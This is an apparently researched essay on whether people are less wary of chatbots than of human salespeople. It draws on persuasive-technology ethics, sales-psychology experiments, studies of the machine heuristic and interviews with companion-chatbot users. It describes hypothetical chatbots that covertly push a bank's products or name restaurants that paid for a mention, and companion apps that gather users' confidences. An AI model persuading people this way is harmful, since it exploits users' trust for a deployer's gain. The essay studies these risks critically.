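# Trust in machines and trust in people: when users lower their guard, and what it means for manipulation

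## The claim and the argument behind it

People are wary of salespeople because they know a salesperson gains from a sale. Since the late 1990s, writers on persuasive computing have argued that people are less wary of a computer, even when the company behind it gains just as much. If those writers are right, whoever controls the computer can influence people more easily than a human seller could, and anyone who wants to manipulate them has a reason to use a machine.

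Suppose a bank customer wants to save some money. A broker recommends the bank's five-year savings plan and earns a commission if the customer signs. The next day the customer asks the chatbot in the bank's app for advice, and it recommends the same plan in nearly the same words. The bank profits from the sale either way. The customer probably thought about the commission while the broker was talking, and perhaps looked up a rival bank's interest rate afterwards. It is much less clear whether the customer takes similar care after reading the chatbot's reply.

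### Where the claim comes from

A small field of study grew out of a 1997 conference session on computers and persuasion led by the Stanford researcher B.J. Fogg. In one of the field's first articles on ethics, *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) imagined a case very close to the bank's, in which the makers of home financial software had arranged with certain companies to push those companies' stocks. They asked whether this differs morally from a stockbroker steering clients towards stocks that pay a bonus commission. They thought it does, but because the software's designer and the broker have the same motive, they looked for the difference in the methods. Two of the eight design principles they proposed rest on a contrast between how people treat a salesperson and how they treat a computer.

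Under Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's disclosure principle, the creators of a persuasive technology should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes. Some persuasion works only as long as people don't notice it or how it works. Buyers discount what a salesperson says about a used car and give more weight to people with no stake in the sale. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander reasoned that users who know about a program's persuasive mechanisms may likewise become more alert to them, which may weaken the mechanisms. They allowed one exception, where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The exception is wide enough that a bank could invoke it to justify a chatbot that never mentions sales targets, if the bank sincerely believes its customers save too little.

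Later versions of the principle are stricter. Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues (2007) dropped the exception in *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, arguing that disclosure makes users less vulnerable to persuasion they might otherwise miss. Atkinson (2006), in *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's work, wanted designers to disclose their intent as soon as a person starts using the program.

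The contrast with human sellers is sharper for the accuracy principle, which forbids persuasive technologies to misinform. People expect human persuaders to bend the truth, so they wonder what a seller has left out, check the story against better sources, and notice sweat or a tremor in the voice. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander wrote that people do not expect dishonesty from technology and have no instinct for detecting it. Their example is a scale that shows a teenage girl a lower weight than her true one, because its designer hopes to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. They object even though the motive is kind and the intended outcome is good. Part of their objection is that if other evidence contradicts the scale, it will lose its power to persuade her, and she may come to mistrust every persuasive technology, including accurate ones.

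On this account, people are vulnerable in two separate ways. They may not suspect the machine, and if they do, they may still have no evidence to judge it by. For example, a customer who wonders whether the chatbot is pushing the bank's own product has no face to read. Honest disclosure helps with both problems, but a general warning to be careful with chatbots helps only with the first.

The claim had little evidence behind it in 1999. To support the statement that people tend to trust what computers tell them, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander cited a companion article in the same magazine issue, *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999). Tseng and Fogg thought that many cultures assume computers to be highly credible, a source of unbiased expertise. But they also reported, with some surprise, that no solid empirical evidence showed people finding computers more credible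 than humans. The studies that had tested the assumption directly found computers no more credible than human experts, and possibly less. This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because the studies compared computers with experts rather than sellers, and a person could easily believe a computer less than a doctor but more than a car dealer.

Fogg turned the reputation of computers into an ethical problem in its own right. Fogg (2003), in *Persuasive Technology*, lists six ethical concerns that he regarded as unique to persuasive technology:

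- its novelty can mask its persuasive intent;
- it can exploit the positive reputation of computers;
- computers can be proactively persistent;
- computers control the interactive possibilities;
- computers can affect people's emotions, but people cannot affect theirs;
- computers cannot shoulder responsibility.

Only the advantages of novelty and reputation involve users not being suspicious enough. A machine could gain an advantage through persistence, or by controlling which options appear on the screen, even over a user who is thoroughly suspicious of it.

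Novelty and reputation can also wear off. Fogg wrote that marketers had long presented computer-based information as more credible than human sources, and that the web, with its many unreliable sites, had seriously challenged this view. Fifteen years later, Cerejo (2018) reviewed Fogg's list from a designer's standpoint in *The Ethics Of Persuasion*. He judged that the web and email were no longer novel and that most people had learned to recognize their tricks, but that mobile apps, voice interfaces and virtual reality were still novel. On this reading, users lower their guard in the early years of each new technology, and a result about websites in 2000 is weak evidence about chatbots now.

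Burtell and Woodside (2023) left the question open in *Artificial Influence*, an analysis of persuasion by AI systems. They observed that people often distrust new technologies, especially if the technology is known to fail or belongs to a corporation or government they do not trust, and that people may trust a system less simply because it is not human. But they added that people might also assume machines are more trustworthy than humans. They treat novelty as a reason for distrust, whereas Fogg lists it as something that hides the persuader's intent. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

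### The terms

*Guard* is a person's readiness to suspect a motive, check what a persuader tells them and withhold personal information. A person can be guarded in one respect and not in another. Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues discuss Amazon's Gold Box, a set of ten discounted products that a customer could open once a day, with a countdown of at most sixty minutes. Amazon's wish to sell was obvious, but its collection of data about the customer was easier to miss. The 1999 article has a starker example in My Secret Pal, a fictional design from a yearly call to students for "dark side" ideas. A doll shares its own secrets with a child, the child confides in return, and the parents later search the record.

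*Trust* is the expectation that another party is competent and will not work against one's interests. A person can expect one without the other, so Tseng and Fogg divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. A customer may be sure that the chatbot calculates compound interest correctly but have no view on whether it works against their interests. *Reliance* is acting on advice or output, whatever one thinks of its source. Someone who signs up for the recommended savings plan because it is late and the form is already open relies on the chatbot without necessarily trusting it.

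The *deployer* is the company, campaign or person who puts a machine in front of users and sets its goals. In the example, the deployer is the bank, even if another firm built the chatbot.

*Persuasion* is an attempt to change what people think or do without forcing them. Fogg's book also excludes deception, so a banner advertisement that falsely warns readers about their computers does not count. By the same standard, neither does the dishonest scale. Burtell and Woodside do not require an attempt. They define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because a system may shift beliefs in ways its designers never intended. The worry about salespeople and machines that do the same job concerns deliberate persuasion.

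*Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons, though the exact definition is disputed. *Rational persuasion*, by contrast, offers honest reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh.

### The argument in four premises

The early writers never set their reasoning out formally, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. People guard against persuaders whose motives they suspect, and this protects them.
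2. Machines arouse less suspicion than human sellers do.
3. The deployer of a machine may have the same motives as a salesperson, so the lower suspicion is unwarranted.
4. Lower suspicion makes people easier to influence.

Therefore machines give manipulators an opening that human sellers lack.

The argument applies to people who know they are dealing with a machine. Cerejo describes a 2018 demonstration in which Google's Duplex system phoned a salon to book an appointment, and the person who answered did not realise the voice was artificial. That person was as guarded as they would be with a human caller, so the case concerns concealed identity rather than trust in machines.

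The conclusion is also limited to one advantage, and Burtell and Woodside list others for both AI systems and humans. An AI system can generate many candidate replies and select the most persuasive, and it never gets tired during a conversation. But it has no body, so it lacks the gestures and mannerisms that people use to decide whom to trust. A skilled broker might therefore outsell the chatbot even if every premise is true. A chatbot that recommends a plan that really suits the customer would also meet less resistance, so manipulators wouldn't be the only ones to benefit.

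### What would confirm or refute each premise

The first premise combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about benefit. The behaviour is easy to test by telling half of a group of customers that the broker earns a commission and seeing whether they ask more questions, compare more offers or buy less. The benefit is harder to show, because a customer who turns the broker down is better off only if the advice was bad. Tseng and Fogg, writing about computers, describe two errors that customers can also make with brokers: the gullibility error of believing a source that is not credible, and the incredulity error of rejecting one that would have been useful. Customers who know about the commission are protected by their guard if they refuse the poor plans and still accept the good ones, but if they refuse both alike, they have exchanged the first error for the second. Which of these happens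 depends largely on whether their persuasion knowledge, meaning their knowledge of persuaders' motives and tactics, is good enough to tell good plans from poor ones.

The cleanest test of the premise that machines arouse less suspicion than people would give everyone the same recommendation from the same bank and vary only whether a broker or a chatbot delivers it. Looser comparisons prove little. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) warned researchers against comparing computers with other persuasive media, because one program and one pamphlet differ in too many ways for a finding about them to generalize. The experiment must also measure suspicion separately from overall trust, since high trust in the chatbot could come entirely from faith in its arithmetic. The premise would be supported if people thought the chatbot had less to gain than the broker, checked its advice less often, or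 told it more about their finances. Equal suspicion of both, or greater suspicion of the chatbot, would count against it. Because familiarity may change the answer, a finding from one decade needs to be retested in the next.

Deployers can clearly have a salesperson's motives. Fogg argued in 1998 that machines have no intentions of their own and inherit them from the people who design a technology to persuade, who give it to someone else to change that person, or who adopt it to change themselves. A chatbot built to sell savings plans inherits the bank's purpose, while if someone buys a calorie counter to eat less, that purpose is the buyer's own. Later definitions allow for persuasion that doesn't serve the user, and *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* quotes one by Kampik and colleagues, under which such a system may affect behaviour "in or against the interests of its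 users".

The step from shared motives to unwarranted trust needs more support. A bank and its broker may both want the sale, but the bank might still hold its chatbot to stricter rules than it can impose on a person who lives on commission. If chatbot recommendations turned out to be less slanted than brokers', some drop in suspicion would be reasonable. Testing this requires evidence about conduct, including what instructions deployers give their systems, who pays for a place in the answers, and whether the recommendations change when the payments do. Tseng and Fogg gave the example of a travellers' kiosk that listed only the restaurants that paid its owner, a bias that users might discover only with time. Burtell and Woodside imagined a chatbot companion that, when its user asks what to have for dinner, names a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

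The last premise is causal, and higher sales alone cannot establish it. If the chatbot sells more plans than the broker, the reason could be lower suspicion, but it could also be better wording or endless patience. To test the premise, an experimenter could keep the machine and its words fixed and change only the suspicion, for instance by telling half of the users that the bank has instructed the chatbot to favour its own products. If those users then follow the advice less often, suspicion gives them some protection. If they follow it just as often, that would count against the premise, even if they say they trust the chatbot very little. Burtell and Woodside give some reason to expect either result. They note that US regulators do not evaluate boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers recognise puffery from an advertiser, and suggest that customers may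 take the same boast much more seriously from a personal assistant they trust. But they also caution that an AI system may persuade people even when they know it is not human.

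## How people guard against human persuaders

In December 2025, Gallup asked Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of 21 occupations. According to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, 75% gave nurses a high or very high rating, and only 7% gave car salespeople one. Quartz's *A new Gallup poll finds that Americans believe car salespeople are more…* gives the full breakdown of answers for the highest- and lowest-rated occupations.

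| Occupation | High or very high | Average | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Medical doctors | 57% | 31% | 11% |
| Advertising practitioners | 10% | 41% | 45% |
| Stockbrokers | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Car salespeople | 7% | 43% | 49% |

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gallup interviewed 1,016 adults, with a margin of error of four points. The ratings were also low in earlier years. In the seventeen yearly readings that Gallup (2024) published, car salespeople never rated above 10%, and advertising practitioners never rated above 15%.

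People elsewhere have similar opinions. In the summer of 2026 the research company Ipsos surveyed 23,537 adults online in 31 countries. It scored each occupation by subtracting the share who thought it untrustworthy from the share who thought it trustworthy. Business Today's *From doctors to influencers, here’s who people trust most and least* (2026) reported scores of +43 for doctors, −10 for bankers, −26 for advertising executives and −44 for social media influencers. Hardly anyone worked as an influencer twenty years ago, so people can evidently learn to distrust a new kind of persuader, at least a human one, fairly quickly.

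Polls like these measure what people think of an occupation, not what they do in a showroom. Almost half of Gallup's respondents rated car salespeople as average, and people who rate them low still buy cars from them. Occupation is also only a rough guide to motive. Some doctors accept payments from drug companies, and most patients don't know whether their own doctor does.

### How a remark becomes a tactic

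The standard account of what happens during a sales conversation is *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, by the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994). They complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders, and described how people acquire and use that knowledge.

In their model, a customer who sits down with the bank's broker draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about savings plans and interest rates. Agent knowledge is about this broker and this bank, for instance that the branch quickly refunded a mistaken fee last year. Persuasion knowledge covers what sellers want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work, whether they are fair, and what a buyer can do about them. The broker knows about the product, the customer and how to sell.

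Suppose the broker mentions having put their own mother's savings into the plan. At first the customer takes this as family news, and perhaps as a sign that the plan is safe. Then it occurs to the customer that brokers tell such stories to get signatures. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. The customer stops thinking about the mother and starts wondering why the broker brought her up, feels a little more distant from the conversation, and may think less of the broker.

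Friestad and Wright call the customer's response coping, which can take forms other than refusal. The customer might ignore the story and ask for the fee schedule, play along in the hope of a better rate, or decide that the plan is good despite the sales talk. Friestad and Wright thought of buyers as people who use what they know about persuasion to pursue their own goals.

Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, showed in four studies that persuasion knowledge can make a seller more credible, although many researchers had come to treat it as another word for scepticism. This makes sense for tactics that a dishonest seller could not easily afford. For example, a buyer who understands why a shop offers a long money-back guarantee has a reason to trust the shop. Isaac and Grayson later argued that experimenters often use sceptical material to bring persuasion knowledge to mind, which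 steers participants towards suspicion. That material may therefore have caused some of the wariness that studies attribute to knowing about tactics.

### When the seller's motive comes to mind

People who know that clerks flatter customers do not always think of it when a clerk flatters them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether they do depends on how readily the persuader's motive comes to mind and how much attention the customer can spare.

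The researchers varied attention by comparing people in the buyer's position with people who only observed the sale. A buyer has to listen, reply and choose all at once, while an observer is free to think about the salesperson's motive. The researchers varied how readily that motive came to mind by having the salesperson compliment the customer either before the purchase, when flattery could help close the sale, or afterwards.

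When the compliment came before the purchase, both buyers and observers suspected a motive and judged the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, observers still tended to suspect a motive, but buyers did so less. Campbell and Kirmani explain this as a two-stage process. People first form an impression without effort (the salesperson seems nice), then correct it, with some effort, for what the salesperson stands to gain. A busy buyer may not reach the second stage unless the motive is obvious.

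Xing also reports, in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, that reminding busy buyers of persuaders' motives in a context unrelated to the sale made them more suspicious of the salesperson, but reminding people of persuasion tactics in general did not. So a customer who has just read an article about commissions may be better prepared for a broker than one who has read about sales techniques.

These experiments mainly measured how sincere the salesperson seemed. The results support the claim that people guard against persuaders whose motives they suspect, if guarding means thinking less of them. We learn little from them about whether the suspicious buyers made better purchases. It is also a little worrying that the person with money at stake was the one less likely to notice the motive.

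### Are people hard to fool?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people need some protection against error and deceit whenever they listen to others, not only when they deal with salespeople. They argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this, which they call epistemic vigilance.

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on the listener, which a falsehood will sometimes do better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would have more and more reason to deceive them, until listeners no longer benefited from listening. Because people do communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that people must adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

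People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk without fear of colliding, but only because each of them loosely monitors where the others are heading and pays more attention when someone lurches. A listener can likewise be relaxed while monitoring the speaker at a low level.

A rival view holds that people believe first and check later, if at all. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which fits the view that belief is automatic. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were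 true. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, who used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance. False claims about a savings plan would also matter to customers, so the reply is a good one for customers who are paying attention to their money.

Sperber and colleagues say that listeners monitor both the content of a message and its source, and that a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent. A person's competence and benevolence can change with the occasion. In their example, one can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Even three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

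Sperber and colleagues summarise a large literature in which adults struggle to detect lies from faces, voices and other non-verbal signs, even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. This weakens Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's point about sweat and trembling voices. If watching a human seller barely helps buyers, they lose little when a chatbot gives them no face to watch. Buyers protect themselves better by knowing what the seller gains, remembering how earlier advice turned out, and checking whether the offer makes sense.

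Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, took the argument further in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising change far fewer minds than people suppose, and succeed mostly by telling people what they already half believe. He also argues that people who can't evaluate a message tend to reject it. On this view, tiredness and distraction are more likely to make people stubborn than gullible.

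This seems to conflict with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy buyers were less suspicious than observers, but both can be true. A distracted customer may find the clerk charming and still not buy the jacket, because it is easier for a seller to make a good impression than to change a decision. A larger problem for Mercier's case is that it mostly concerns mass persuasion, where everyone gets the same message and can walk away. A broker talks to one customer at a time about a product the customer barely understands, and the customer came in wanting advice. Even if people adjust their trust well on average, they may do it badly when dealing with a broker.

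### Suspicion of sincere sellers

People can also be too suspicious. The organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer coined the term *sinister attribution error* for the habit of reading bad motives into other people's behaviour without enough reason. Three marketing researchers looked for this error among 102 students who bought sunglasses at a kiosk in a Canadian student union. According to *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006), clerks told some customers before they paid that the sunglasses looked good on them, and told others the same thing after they had paid. The clerks chatted with a control group but did not compliment them. All the customers then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how trustworthy the clerk was.

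Main, Dahl and Darke (2007), in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, concluded from a set of experiments that buyers react to flattery more negatively than the situation warrants. In one experiment, customers distrusted a clerk who complimented them after they had paid, even though the compliment came too late to win the sale and so should have counted against the clerk less, or not at all. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2004) found that people who read about a purchase were harsher than they should have been towards flattery after the sale. People who were really shopping distinguished even less between early and late compliments, and responded simply to whether there had been a compliment.

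A little suspicion could be reasonable even after the sale, since a clerk who flatters a customer then may hope that the customer will come back, or will not return the sunglasses next week. The results also fit poorly with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that buyers relax when the compliment comes late. This is partly because Campbell and Kirmani compared buyers with observers, while the kiosk experiment compared flattered customers with customers who heard no flattery. A late compliment could arouse less suspicion in a buyer than in an onlooker and still do the clerk more harm than saying nothing. But that would not explain why real shoppers paid so little attention to the timing, and an experiment at a single kiosk with 102 students cannot settle the question.

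In a later experiment, Main, Guo and White (2019, *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*) changed the seller's role and kept his behaviour the same. They set up a table of free chocolates near the entrance of a business school. The man at the table told some passers-by that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. In a separate pretest, people rated the consultant as much more likely than the student to be trying to sell something (5.48 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale). An observer timed how long each of the 84 participants stayed.

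Participants who had worked in sales stayed 3.69 minutes with the student and 2.83 with the man from the company. Those who had never worked in sales stayed about as long with either, 3.10 and 3.13 minutes. Main and colleagues interpret this as blanket defensiveness among ordinary consumers, who treat every persuader as a potential manipulator. The times do not quite support that interpretation, because the inexperienced participants fell between the two extremes and could just as well have been equally unconcerned about both men. The experiment does show that they failed to use a plain cue about motive that participants with sales experience used. Persuasion knowledge gained from working in sales seems to make people more discriminating, which is more useful than making them warier.

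Suspicion can also spread from dishonest sellers to honest ones. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, reports experiments by Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie in which a deceptive ad made people respond less favorably to later ads, including those from other companies, even 24 hours later. Honest advertisers lose business this way, and customers miss out on products they would have liked.

People who spot an insincere compliment can also still be influenced by it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) describes experiments in which participants read a flattering leaflet from a clothes store. When participants had to choose immediately between two stores' coupons, 54% took the flattering store's, compared with 80% when they chose after a delay. They had consciously discounted the flattery, but their favourable feeling about the store outlasted the objection. The questionnaire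 at the sunglasses kiosk came straight after the purchase, so it could not have detected a delayed effect like this.

### When the adviser admits the conflict

In all these experiments, customers had to work out the seller's motive for themselves. It would seem to help if advisers disclosed to clients what they themselves stood to gain, and governments and professional bodies rely heavily on such disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes it.

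Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effects of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest. One participant guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for a more accurate guess. Another, who had a better look at the jar, gave advice. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the guessers learned how their adviser was paid.

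Disclosing the conflict of interest could leave guessers worse off. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their interest. In an invented example, the jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden interest suggests $24, and the guesser takes off $1 and guesses $23. An adviser who has disclosed the interest suggests $28. The guesser is more cautious this time and takes off $4, but the resulting guess of $24 is further from the truth.

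In follow-up work, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined why advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some do it strategically, because they expect the client to discount their advice. Others feel that having warned the client makes it morally acceptable. Clients find it hard to correct for the exaggeration because they would need to know how far this adviser has strayed from the truth, which they can't learn from the disclosure alone. Cain and colleagues found that presenting biased advice alongside unbiased advice helped. A second opinion from someone with nothing to sell may therefore help the bank's customer more than knowing about the commission.

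Other laboratory experiments have had better results with disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers think that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the harm outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker are doubtful, because the experiments with good results tended to make it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is persuasive. A broker who recommends the five-year plan probably believes in it, so a client won't detect the bias by looking for deliberate lies.

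Evidence from medicine is mixed and mostly concerns how advisers behave. The paper *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews what happened when American laws required the disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed its law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both generic and branded. A federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. The Massachusetts result suggests that disclosure can restrain advisers even if clients never read it. It is unclear whether patients lost only unnecessary prescriptions or some useful ones too.

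The evidence for the first premise is therefore stronger on how people behave than on whether they benefit. People become wary when they see signs of a motive, such as a sales job, a compliment before the purchase or an admitted commission. But these signs can be present when the advice is sound and missing when it is slanted. The experimenters mostly measured trust, and hardly ever checked whether wary customers turned down good offers. A customer who walks out because the broker praised their good sense loses five years of interest if the five-year plan really was the best one on offer.

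## Why people believe and confide in machines

Customers become wary of a broker when something reminds them of the commission. A bank's chatbot gives them fewer reminders, because it earns no commission and the bank that profits from the sale is out of sight. Customers may relax because they see the chatbot as an impartial tool, like a calculator, or because they have come to see it as a companion that is patient and friendly at any hour. Human qualities are part of what makes a companion seem safe, but a tool seems safe because it lacks them, so a design that encourages one impression can weaken the other.

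### The machine as a neutral instrument

The *machine heuristic* is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, neutral and secure than people. Someone who follows it trusts a program once they see a sign that a machine is at work, without examining that particular program.

In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), the communication researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket online with the help of a human or machine chat agent. Once the agent had found a flight, it asked for their credit card details. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the participants then reported whether they intended to provide them. They also responded to five statements about machines, which measured how strongly they believed in the machine heuristic.

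On average, people were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human agent. The difference came from those who already believed that machines are safer. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to give the machine their details, but no more willing to give them to the human agent. Carelessness with cards is unlikely to explain this, since careless people would have trusted the human agent too. But Sundar and Kim measured the belief rather than creating it, so something that tends to go with it, such as years of trouble-free online shopping, might explain the result.

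The worry in this experiment was also narrow. People hesitate to read out a card number because a clerk might copy it down. A traveller can trust a machine not to steal the number and still wonder whether it has picked the flight that earns the agency the most.

Sundar suggested to Penn State that people trust machines with private information because machines don't gossip or intend to use it unlawfully. The people who run the machines may well intend to, and Sundar warned that they could exploit this trust. Sundar also advised designers who want to increase trust to make clear that their system is a machine with no human in the loop, adding that they must behave ethically. A dishonest deployer could follow this advice without lying, since the system really is a machine.

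Some people believe that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, call this belief the negative machine heuristic. They call the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans the positive machine heuristic.

Which belief comes to mind depends partly on the task. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults the work of human or AI fact-checkers and found that both beliefs predicted how much participants trusted the checkers. Participants were more likely to think of a machine's lack of human judgment when the checker weighed evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news. Similarly, the bank's customer might trust the chatbot's arithmetic but doubt its opinion on whether a couple expecting a baby should lock up their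 savings for five years. That doubt would be useful, because the bank has an interest in what the chatbot recommends. But the customer would be doubting whether the chatbot understands families, and that doubt might fade once the chatbot seemed to understand them.

### Distrust of people

Some people may trust machines mainly because they think poorly of other people. Molina and Sundar tested this with 676 Americans, who believed they were trying out a system for moderating social media. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, each participant saw a post and learned whether the system had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal ideation, and whether an AI, a human or both together had made the decision.

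Participants who distrusted other people trusted the AI's decisions more, apparently because they considered machines accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted the AI more, which the researchers thought might reflect distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced users of information technology trusted the AI less because they believed machines miss the nuances of human language.

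Despite these differences, users did not generally prefer machines. *When AI moderates online content* reports an experiment with the same number of people and the same two kinds of post. It found that users trusted AI as much as human moderators, depending on which heuristic came to mind.

The study doesn't show whether this pattern carries over to sales. A content moderator has nothing to sell, the participants had no money at stake, and distrusting people in general is different from distrusting sellers. If the pattern does carry over, people who think all brokers are dishonest might be among the easiest customers for a chatbot to persuade, even though they would be the hardest for a human seller.

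Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia where they would turn for guidance in 30 situations. The students could choose an adult, a peer, a priest, a voice assistant, or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the adult 35% of the time and the AI 28% of the time. They mostly preferred the AI for factual questions, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones.

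Students who trusted adults, peers and priests less chose the AI more often. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this deferred trust, meaning that distrust of other people leads users to rely on AI instead. The data fit that description but cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not change anyone's trust in people to see what happened. The group was also small and came from a single university. The students with the most trust in AI tended to use technology less, which agrees with the American study. That is what we would expect if, as Fogg thought, the good reputation of computers wears off with experience.

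### How much people trust AI

The Gallup and Ipsos polls covered only occupations, so they don't show how the public rates chatbots compared with car salespeople.

The Colombian students rated people and machines in the same questionnaire before they chose their guides. Adults averaged 3.67, peers 3.58, AI 3.16, voice assistants 2.78 and priests 2.47. AI therefore scored lower than ordinary people but higher than priests, whose work depends on people confiding in them. The questionnaire did not include salespeople, and a sample of 55 students does not represent public opinion in Colombia or elsewhere.

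A single rating also wouldn't show people's reasons for it. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) collected about 3,000 written explanations from more than 450 people in over 30 countries. They read short pitches for fictional products, two at a time, and said which they would trust more and why. In many answers, participants gave reasons for caution, saying that humans do the job better, that nobody should trust a system they can't question, that anything called AI is risky, or that the world is too messy for algorithms. Others reasoned as the machine heuristic predicts. One man, for example, thought a jury could do with "as much objective help as it can get".

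A few respondents considered who was deploying the system. One woman in Spain had heard that automated investment advisers sometimes experiment on their customers, and stressed that their designers had intended this. But respondents' wariness could also depend on wording, so a company could apparently get past it by changing a word. Inie had written some of the pitches without fashionable terms, and some people trusted those products more because they assumed no AI was involved. One respondent preferred a system because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when Inie had only called them "weighted networks".

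Inie chose not to count how many people held each view, and participants had to pick one product even if they trusted neither. So the answers show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common those reasons are.

### The machine as company

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply the rules of social life to computers. In their best-known experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a second computer or on paper, much as people soften their criticism of someone who is listening. The effect also appeared with a computer that displayed only text.

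Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review a series of such experiments, including some in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers. They call these responses mindless because people fall into a social habit without thinking about it. Since the participants already knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt, their social responses are harder to correct than the machine heuristic, which is a belief that someone could argue with.

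People who respond to a machine as they would to a person do not always lower their guard, because they also have habits for dealing with salespeople. A customer may respond to a bank's chatbot as they would to a salesperson, and a compliment before the purchase may annoy them just as it would in a shop. Responding socially to a machine lowers people's guard only when the machine takes on a role they normally trust, such as that of a friend.

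The finding may also not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggested that Nass's theory, "computers are social actors" (CASA), may hold only for new technologies. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will still apply to chatbots, which are newer and give off many more social cues than a desktop computer. In *One size fits all?*, however, participants did not show robots the consideration they show humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

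The best evidence that people can treat chatbots as company comes from those who sought them out as companions. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which play the part of a friend or partner. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew. The chatbot was always available, remembered what they had told it, and had no contact with anyone else in their lives. One user saw a Replika companion as someone to talk to, and found it easier to confide in her because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". That user found the chatbot both warm like a friend and harmless because it was a machine, so these two reasons for lowering one's guard can reinforce each other.

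Chiu and Foote distinguish privacy between the user and the chatbot from privacy between the user and the company that runs it. A human friend on a messaging app is separate from the company that runs the app, but anything a user tells a companion chatbot goes straight to the company. The users they interviewed understood this and held some things back. One shared only "medium range" secrets. But some found they had revealed more than they meant to, and many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with their data. Chiu and Foote recruited partly from a forum for Replika enthusiasts and deliberately looked for people who had confided in a chatbot, so casual users may be more reserved.

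Conversations with chatbots can become very personal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed donated chat histories. Among the conversations in which users revealed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. People who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and the link was stronger among those who disclosed more. Chatbots may not be the cause, since unhappy people may have more to confide. Either way, the users who disclose most may be among the easiest to exploit.

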